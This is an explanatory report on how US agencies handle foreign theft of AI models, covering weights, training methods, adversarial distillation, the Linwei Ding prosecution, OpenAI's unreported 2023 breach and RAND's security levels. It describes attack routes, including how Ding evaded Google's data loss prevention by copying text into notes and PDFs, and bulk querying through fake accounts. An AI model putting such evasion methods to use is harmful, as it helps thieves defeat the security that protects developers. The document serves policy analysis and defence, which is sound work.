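# How US intelligence agencies assess and respond to the theft of AI models by foreign states

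## What model theft is and which US agencies deal with it

AI model theft is taking a trained AI model, or the knowledge and data used to build one, without the developer's permission. In the United States, the main targets are the frontier laboratories, the private companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Foreign states and companies, which US officials say are chiefly Chinese, try to obtain this material by recruiting employees, breaking into networks, and querying American models in bulk to train their own on the answers. Several US intelligence and security agencies work on the problem, but American law generally bars them from accessing the private computers that hold the models unless the company agrees or legal process compels it. The agencies therefore depend a good deal on what the companies notice and choose to report.

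### What a thief can take

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. Toner (2026), the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that the file for today's leading models is probably several terabytes. Moving that much data out of a company is hard but possible, and a thief who succeeds gets the model without needing a research team, months of work and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to develop it.

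According to the research organisation RAND (2024), someone who steals a model's weights also needs its architecture (the structure of the model before training begins) and enough computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer's monitoring and restrictions no longer apply to the stolen copy. Reproducing the weights without stealing them takes computing power, data and algorithmic progress, and training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are for an older generation of models, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a stolen one is why most specialists rank weights as the first thing to protect.

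Training methods can also be stolen. Toner calls them algorithmic secrets, a term that covers architectures, the "recipe" of training steps, practical know-how and untried research ideas. Such a secret may fit in a single sentence, while the source code for a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen weights give a thief a capability that works immediately, while a stolen method gives the capacity to build models and carries over to every later one. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had obtained the technique before its publication would have gained no model, but could have improved each one they trained from then on. A method is of little use without chips,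 data and engineers, though a thief who lacks them can still sell it to a laboratory that has them.

Training data matters somewhat less as a secret, because much of it comes from public websites or commercial sellers. The valuable part is the data a laboratory has made or commissioned, such as expert-written examples and large collections of ratings. Toner also lists hardware, but says stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to a leading-edge factory, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, owns nearly all of those.

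### Three routes, and who can see each

An insider can copy files or leave with what he knows. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, copied files. The employer is best placed to detect copying because it holds the access logs and knows who needs which documents, but those logs don't record know-how shared in conversation. The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability in their scheme. Employers also hold back from closely vetting and monitoring staff, which Toner notes state employment law may discourage. An agency that collects foreign intelligence by intercepting communications or running human sources abroad may detect the recruiter or the company waiting for the files.

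The network defender (the company's security staff, and whoever hosts its servers) has the best chance of catching an intrusion from outside. RAND judged that the size of the weights makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. SecurityWeek noted that a skilled intruder can copy the file and leave without altering the original, so nobody knows it was taken. Both can be true, because several terabytes leaving a network are conspicuous only if someone is measuring what leaves.

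The known break-ins have taken information other than frontier models' weights. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading laboratories, so the breach was of Mercor's defenses rather than a laboratory's. Toner's list of thefts from top firms includes both incidents but no theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only partly reassuring, because such a theft might never come to light.

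Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", which does not require breaking into any systems. The technique is common and often legitimate. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics distil commercial models for research. The US government calls it "adversarial distillation" when it is done at scale, without permission and by deception. The term appears in NSTM-4, a White House memorandum of April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises the document. In practice the perpetrator opens accounts, often under false identities, sends the model large numbers of prompts through the interface that paying customers use, and keeps the answers as training data.

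Distillation does not involve taking a model's weights and cannot fully reproduce the model, but it lets a rival shorten or skip some stages of its own training. Nobody has publicly established how much this helps, though Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese laboratories keep pace. Whether distillation counts as theft is also disputed. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as referring to "theft via distillation", while the laboratories themselves found a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract.

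The model provider is the first to see distillation because every prompt passes through its servers, and Google Cloud advises any organisation that sells access to a model to watch for it. A single account may look like a busy customer, so the evidence is usually a similarity between thousands of accounts. A provider that filters too strictly will block honest users. The provider's own records don't show who ordered the distillation. Toner asked the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their campaigns, whether their government helps, and whether there are emails or memos that set out the plans.

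### The agencies and their remits

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 agencies and offices of the intelligence community. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, divides the work among them. Two other bodies that matter for model theft are outside the community.

| Body | In the intelligence community? | What it does | Main limit |
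|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI, with its National Counterintelligence and Security Center | Yes | Coordinates the agencies and their joint assessments; the centre leads on policy against foreign spying and warns outsiders | Relies on other agencies for nearly all collection |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Yes | Intercepts foreign communications; helps to defend military and classified networks | Has no general power to monitor private US networks |
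| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Yes | Recruits human sources abroad and analyses what all the agencies collect | Statute denies it police powers and any internal-security function |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Its intelligence arm | Leads counterintelligence inside the United States and investigates federal crimes | Needs consent or legal process to search |
| Office of Intelligence and Analysis, Department of Homeland Security | Yes | Passes intelligence to states, cities and companies | Collects only openly or from public sources |
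| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | No | Helps civilian agencies and companies to defend their networks; publishes warnings | Companies may ignore its advice |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Department of Commerce | No | Tests models and develops voluntary standards with the laboratories | Cannot compel a laboratory to take part |

A laboratory's usual points of contact are the FBI, CISA and two small voluntary programmes that Toner singles out. One is in the NSA's AI Security Center and the other is at CAISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. ODNI's counterintelligence centre also addresses people outside government. One of its bulletins, announced in ODNI's *Newsroom*, warned universities about foreign threats to their research.

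In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It asks several agencies, including the FBI, ODNI and the National Cyber Director's office, to form "deep, proactive" ties with AI developers, according to Government Executive (2026). The Secretary of Commerce, who oversees CAISI, is not among the memorandum's listed addressees (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

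The government has been asking for closer relations while cutting some of the offices that would conduct them. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut ODNI's workforce by more than 40 per cent and disband its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which had combined the agencies' reporting on intrusions since 2015. In Federal News Network's *ODNI reforms to disband cyber threat intel unit* (2025), Michael Daniel, who helped to set up the center as President Obama's cyber coordinator, said it was created because agencies often gave the White House different answers, with differing degrees of confidence, about who was behind an intrusion. Gabbard's office called the center redundant and moved its functions to other parts of ODNI, including the National Intelligence Council. Daniel objected that the council studies long-term trends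 and does not coordinate daily reporting, and that taking on the center's work would leave it no time for its own research. If he is right, coordination on cases such as a break-in at an AI laboratory would suffer.

The counterintelligence centre came under threat a month later. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) cited current and former officials who expected ODNI to shrink or close it, and Collins (2025), in *ODNI Planning Job Cuts at Intelligence Coordination Centers*, described plans for significant job cuts. Because the centre was established by statute, abolishing it would have required an act of Congress. It was still operating in 2026. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* reports that Gabbard instructed it to act against foreign intelligence services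 planning cyber-attacks on US interests.

Counterintelligence squads in many of the FBI's 56 field offices had only 50 to 60 per cent of their posts filled because managers had moved agents and analysts to violent crime and immigration, according to five anonymous sources in NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026). *FBI teams that investigate foreign espionage hit by cuts, NPR finds* (Lucas, 2026) added that the bureau had lost more than 1,500 special agents under the present administration, and that newcomers to counterintelligence take a long time to learn the work. An FBI spokesperson called the account false and pointed to counterintelligence task forces of more than 1,500 people. That figure includes staff from partner agencies and local police, so it does not really answer the claim about the squads. Neither side has published the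 staffing numbers that would settle the dispute.

### Why the agencies cannot simply watch a laboratory's network

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals against unreasonable searches. The federal wiretap law, which dates from 1968 and has covered electronic communications since 1986, forbids the government to intercept traffic without a court order unless an exception applies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 governs surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes. To target someone in the United States under that act, the government must generally persuade a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to collect information about "US persons", which normally include American corporations, only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved.

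Investigators have more options when the company consents. A company may monitor its own systems to protect them and give what it finds to the government. Since 2001, the owner of a computer has also been able to authorise investigators to intercept an intruder's communications on it. Without the owner's cooperation, the FBI can use a subpoena, a warrant or another order, but each requires some idea of what to look for.

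Evidence of model theft is therefore split between the government and private companies. The NSA can follow a foreign hacking group on foreign networks and may learn that it is targeting an American laboratory. Once the group works from a rented server in the United States, or from accounts registered to fictitious American customers, the laboratory and its suppliers hold most of the evidence. Toner told the senators that Congress and the executive branch have little visibility into frontier AI development in general, which makes it even harder for an agency to know what would be worth stealing.

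### Assessments, warnings and prosecutions

How an agency uses its information depends on its audience. Analysts write intelligence assessments to answer policymakers' questions, often before anyone could prove the answers. They weigh intercepts, human reports and technical traces against one another, then state how probable they think a conclusion is and, separately, how much confidence they have in it. The intelligence community's standards give probability terms numerical ranges. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, so a sound judgement that something is likely can have up to a 45 per cent chance of being wrong.

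A cybersecurity warning gives the people who run networks and services indicators, which are technical signs they can search for, such as addresses, account patterns or types of query. It also recommends countermeasures. The warning is mostly still useful when no one knows who is responsible, because a provider can close a cluster of fraudulent accounts without knowing whether a Chinese ministry approved them. Warnings can also contain assessments. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

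In a criminal case, prosecutors must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, using evidence that the defence can examine and challenge. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, they must show that the material was a trade secret, that its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the defendant knowingly took it. The act's more serious charge also requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. A conviction can establish one person's acts far more firmly than an intelligence assessment does, but it may not settle whether foreign officials directed them. Prosecutors also need a defendant they can bring to court, and they may have to drop a charge if proving it would expose a secret source.

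The FBI does both law enforcement and intelligence work, and its agents do not always want an arrest. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that it is sometimes better to trace a network back to its source and then dismantle it, or trade its members for something more valuable.

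## The Google insider case and the FBI's role, 2022 to 2026

The FBI arrested Linwei Ding, and his prosecution provides probably the fullest public account of how an insider takes AI technology out of an American company. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He copied confidential files about the company's AI data centres for almost a year, and during and after that time he sought a job and then investors in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence, which currently leaves the theft convictions in place but no court finding that Ding meant to help China's government.

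### What Ding took and how he moved it

Ding wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen material into seven categories. They cover Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and the machines that hold them; its GPU systems; the software that lets thousands of chips share a job; and a custom network card that moves data between machines. Ding took designs for the systems that train models, and none of the categories covers model weights.

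Published figures for the size of the theft differ because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages for everything the engineer transferred. Prosecutors alleged 105 trade secrets, according to The Wire China. The "more than two thousand pages" in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* probably refers only to those alleged secrets.

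Google logged file transfers and ran a data loss prevention system to monitor for company material leaving its network. Ding got around this system by copying text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading the PDFs to a personal Google Cloud account. The Justice Department alleged that this helped him evade immediate detection, presumably because a newly made PDF lacks the labels and history of the original document. These uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

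About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software that distributes AI training work across a data centre. He did not tell Google about either company. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, and that November signed an agreement giving one of its affiliates 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital. A document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group referred to experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

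### How Google found out, and when the FBI came in

Google first caught Ding after he uploaded a further, smaller set of files to a second personal account on about 2 December 2023, while he was in China. He told a company investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed an affidavit saying he had permanently deleted all the non-public material he held. He did not mention the thousand or more files he had taken earlier. Google seems to have accepted his explanation, since according to the prosecutors' chronology it did not search his older network activity for another three weeks.

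On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Prosecutors said he also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which puts the download after the affidavit.

On about 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It cut off his access, locked his laptop remotely and found the uploads in his activity history. Footage from the entrance of his building also showed investigators that another employee had scanned Ding's badge on three days when he was in China. Google's security software raised an alert when an employee's badge and login showed different locations, but this worked only if employees carried their own badges.

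Nineteen months had passed since the first upload, and nearly eight since the main series ended. Google had the evidence in its logs throughout, but had no reason to examine Ding's past activity until he pitched his company in public. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour, though "not quite as blatantly". An insider who quietly passed the same files to an established company would have given Google much less reason to investigate, so Ding's case may be weak evidence of how well employers detect careful thieves.

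The FBI's first recorded step is a search of Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. A week later, agents obtained a warrant for his two cloud accounts and found the files. The Justice Department consistently credits Google with the discovery and mentions no earlier FBI involvement. An intelligence tip could have prompted the events of 29 December without appearing in an indictment, but the officials who praised the investigation after the verdict thanked Google for its cooperation and mentioned no tip. On the public evidence, the FBI acted quickly once it learned of the theft but did not help discover it.

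Agents arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors widened the case to fourteen counts in February 2025, adding the espionage charges.

### What economic espionage requires

The Economic Espionage Act contains two offences that share most of their elements. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Prosecutors must show that the defendant meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, and requires that the defendant intended or foresaw a benefit to a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", meaning any body, including a company, that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors.

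Ding tried to have the charges dismissed by arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the statute "requires no such government interaction", Courthouse News reported. The offence is therefore broader than its name suggests, since a person can commit it alone if he expects a foreign state to gain.

Prosecutors tried to prove that expectation from Ding's documents. His slides for investors cited Chinese government policies on AI. In late 2023 he applied to a state-sponsored "talent programme" in Shanghai, one of several Chinese schemes that reward people for bringing expertise from abroad. He wrote in the application that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at the international level. A Zhisuan memo from December 2023 described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. The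 Justice Department also said that he intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. Before the trial, Chhabria considered this kind of evidence sufficient for the charge to proceed, according to PYMNTS.

Ding's lawyers contested the theft itself, arguing in their opening that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)). In closing, they said prosecutors had no evidence that he meant to use the files for his start-up or for China. The jury rejected both arguments. Chhabria upheld the theft verdict in June 2026, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)).

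The espionage verdict failed because the thefts that prosecutors had put to the jury ran from May 2022 to April 2023, while nearly all the evidence about the Chinese state came from September to December 2023. At a hearing on the verdict, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in the autumn. Prosecutors answered that Ding could have conceived the plan as early as May 2022. They also pointed to his December download, which fell within the period of the Chinese state evidence, and called it part of one continuing crime. Chhabria objected that they had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

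Chhabria's order of 20 August also addressed the substance of the case. He found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government affiliations, or that Ding intended to hand secrets to officials. By late 2023, Chhabria wrote, the evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Roman Rozhavsky, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, had announced in January that Ding stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government". That was a stronger claim than the charge required, and the trial evidence did not support it.

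Economic espionage is not easy to prove, even when the defendant is state-owned. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its roughly fifteen-year-old case against the Pangang companies mid-trial, and it cannot bring those charges again. The case concerned DuPont's process for making a white pigment, and Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes it as the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Economic Espionage Act.

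### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge also ordered Ding to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Chhabria went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it understated what he called a systematic and brazen theft (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding*).

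Other engineers have received longer sentences. Chenguang Gong got 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project before joining Uber, got 18 months in 2020. The comparison is rough because different judges weighed different losses. Still, Ding got a shorter sentence than Levandowski, even though Levandowski took Google's secrets to an American rival. This suggests that the Chinese destination added little to Ding's sentence once the espionage counts were gone.

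Ding has appealed his theft conviction, and the Justice Department has appealed the judge's decision to acquit him of espionage. The department can appeal the acquittal because a win would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

In the meantime, on 19 October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, under a January 2023 law on trade-secret theft. Unlike at Ding's trial, the government does not have to prove in court that China's government stood to gain. MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The denial seems inconsistent with the 7 per cent agreement in the indictment, although a signed agreement does not prove that any money was paid. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that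 the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

### The break-in that OpenAI did not report

FBI agents searched Ding's home eight days after Google discovered his uploads. OpenAI, by contrast, handled the 2023 intrusion into its internal messaging on its own. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker took material from an employee discussion forum but did not reach the systems that hold and build the company's models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but made no public announcement, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

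They may have been right about him. But OpenAI had only its own evidence, and attribution is the part of the work that a company is least equipped to do. An agency could have compared the intruder's methods and addresses with those of foreign groups it was already following, but it had no reason to do so without a report from the company.

OpenAI had little legal reason to volunteer information. State breach-notification laws mainly protect personal data. The federal rule on disclosing serious cyber incidents to investors took effect later in 2023 and covers companies with publicly traded securities, but OpenAI was privately owned. A company that calls the FBI also risks bad publicity, requests for its logs and devices, and having to discuss its secrets at trial. Google accepted that last risk in the Ding case, where jurors reviewed more than 100 of its internal documents, according to Bloomberg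 Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

When a company does not report an intrusion, the agencies don't get the indicators that might connect it to one at another laboratory. They cannot warn the next target, and any count they make of thefts from AI companies will be too low by an unknown amount. The FBI sometimes learns of an intrusion first and notifies the victim, but only if it has already spotted the intruder elsewhere.

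### Outreach to employers and the China Initiative

The FBI has tried to make companies more willing to come forward. In October 2023, while Ding was still employed by Google, the bureau hosted the heads of the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security services in Silicon Valley, and together they issued advice to technology companies on protecting their innovations. After the Ding verdict, Sanjay Virmani, who runs the bureau's San Francisco office, called partnership with companies such as Google "critical". Neither he nor Rozhavsky explained what the FBI tells AI laboratories about recruitment or vetting. Ding's case suggests that such advice should include checking for undeclared outside jobs and searching an employee's older activity as soon as one unauthorised upload is discovered.

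There are few other AI cases to draw advice from. Rozhavsky described Ding's conviction as the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, and after the August ruling there are no such convictions. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before he left for OpenAI, but that was a civil suit about a move between two American companies.

Critics object that this work puts researchers under suspicion because they were born in China. Much of their evidence comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The department set it up to fight economic espionage, but many of its cases accused academics of concealing Chinese posts or funding. In 2021, the American Institute of Physics reported critics' complaints that prosecutors were pursuing people guilty at worst of minor administrative lapses.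 The department argued that such concealment reflected a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything or spied.

Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, became the best-known example. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a Chinese affiliation from NASA, which had funded his research. The jury deadlocked, and the judge then acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive the agency. Hu's lawyer said that the FBI, under orders to find Chinese economic espionage, had "concocted a crime where one did not exist" (Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*).

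The bureau has replied that it investigates conduct and that its dispute is with the Chinese government. In a 2020 speech, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said it was opening a China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours, a figure California Insider repeats. He added that the threat was not about the Chinese people or Chinese Americans. When Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department's national security chief, ended the China Initiative in 2022, he said he had found no sign that bias had driven its cases, but conceded that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception. Olsen still held that post when prosecutors charged Ding two years later.

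Ding made a related complaint, that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chhabria rejected it in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The theft charges are a poor example of what the critics describe, because Ding lied to his employer and had a colleague fake his attendance. The espionage charges are a closer match, because part of the case for them was that he quoted government policy to investors and hoped for state customers. Many founders of a computing company in China would do the same whether or not they had stolen anything.

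The FBI has a practical reason to take the objection seriously. Engineers are the first to know when a recruiter approaches them, and they are less likely to report it if they expect to become suspects.

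## Model weights become an intelligence priority, 2023 and 2024

Linwei Ding took designs from Google, and the hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 took staff discussions. During 2023 and 2024, American officials also began to prepare for attempts to steal the models themselves. The NSA set up a centre for AI security, RAND published a scale for judging how well a laboratory protects its weights, and President Biden signed a memorandum that told officials to look harder for foreign spying on the AI industry. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

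### The NSA's AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023. An NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a significant challenge to national security, according to DailyAI's *The NSA announces new security center for AI threats* (2023). The centre brought together the agency's existing work on AI security. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) describes the centre's main task as developing best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks so that defence contractors and the national security agencies can adopt AI safely.

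Preventing theft was a smaller part of the centre's mandate. Nakasone said the centre would "help industry understand the threats against their intellectual property", The Washington Times (2023) reported. He placed it inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies, and wanted it to draw on foreign intelligence, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. In principle, if NSA staff learn from foreign communications that a hacking group is interested in AI laboratories, they can warn the companies through an office the companies already know. In 2024, Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, also listed protecting intellectual property among the centre's uses (Clark, in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*). Neither general cited a theft that the centre had helped to stop.

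The NSA does not publish the centre's headcount or budget, so its guidance is the main public evidence of what it does. The centre released its first document, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, on 15 April 2024 (Werner, *NSA Unveils Comprehensive Guidance for Secure Deployment of AI Systems*, 2024). The guidance is for defence contractors and the operators of national security systems who run AI that someone else built (SatNews, *NSA publishes guidance for strengthening AI system security*, 2024). It advises them to isolate the storage that holds a model's weights and to harden the interfaces that give access to it. It was not written for the frontier laboratories that train the models and hold the original weights. In May 2025 the centre released joint guidance on securing the data used in AI systems, and that December the NSA joined other agencies in advising on AI in industrial control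 systems (NSA, *News & Highlights*).

Congress has since tried to push the NSA to address the theft of AI models. It first wrote the centre into law in the defence authorisation act for 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504* lists the centre's duties as promoting secure adoption and developing guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques, meaning ways to manipulate an AI system or extract information about it. In 2025, Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would have the centre write a security playbook for advanced AI (FedScoop). According to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*, the playbook was expected to cover the theft of weights and threats from insiders.

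A similar requirement became law on 18 December 2025. The NSA's director must now develop and update guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). In July 2026, the NSA's website still included the centre, but the newest AI press release it listed was for the industrial-control guidance from December 2025 (NSA's *Press Releases & Statements*). The law allows for classified guidance, so the laboratories may have received guidance that the NSA has not published.

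### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* gave officials and laboratories their first common vocabulary for describing how secure a model is, and most later work has adopted it. Before then, a company might promise "strong" protection without saying against whom. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including six government information-security specialists and fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

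| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; logs of who has access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that resist copying; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
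| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on an isolated network except in production use; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

The researchers also listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords to bribery, extortion and military takeover. The list includes distillation because the report covers the copying and mimicry of weights as well as outright theft. For each vector, the experts estimated from one to five how likely a single attempt by each class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company. By these estimates, eight vectors were probably infeasible for the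 three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones. A company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore all eight and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

RAND concluded that no one could reach SL5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. Part of the reason is technical, since a laboratory has to keep its model online for customers, while SL5 calls for extreme isolation of the weights and for specialised hardware that nobody had yet developed. The other part is that companies know too little about how states attack. Leading states hold stocks of "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the maker, and some of their methods are years ahead of anything public. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company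 that learns only from published incidents will therefore underestimate the threat, and most of the people who could correct it work for governments.

This conclusion rests on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed much more about the lower levels and the danger from insiders.

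Later work has extended the scale. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for training methods, with 44 attack vectors, and also found that the two highest levels might need government support. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for AI data centres. Neither work shows that a laboratory has reached SL5.

In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the laboratories' actual security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. If so, those developers were not meeting an SL2 requirement.

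The published commitments mostly set security targets. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND security levels for models that reach certain capabilities, but does not report which level the company has reached. Anthropic came closer to describing defences in use in May 2025, when it activated what it calls its ASL-3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. These were meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. That roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3, though Anthropic did not claim a RAND level and no outside body has published a rating of any laboratory.

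### National Security Memorandum 25

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). Most of it concerns the government's own use of AI, but section 3.2, on foreign intelligence threats, states that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security goals. Under the intelligence community's standards, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 per cent. The memorandum does not assess whether any of these states had succeeded.

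The first order gave the National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review the President's Intelligence Priorities and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, two documents that guide US intelligence work. The reviewers were to recommend changes to help the agencies better identify and assess threats to the AI industry and related industries such as chip design.

The second gave ODNI 180 days to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. Biden did not define "node," but the term would naturally cover a chip factory, a cloud provider or a supplier of training data such as Mercor. ODNI had to work with the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and all of them were to keep reducing the risks they found.

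Two further clauses deal with what foreigners might acquire without hacking, for example when a board seat gives an investor access to a model's weights. Biden used the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating or using a model, and the definition lists weights first. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to such artifacts or to training techniques.

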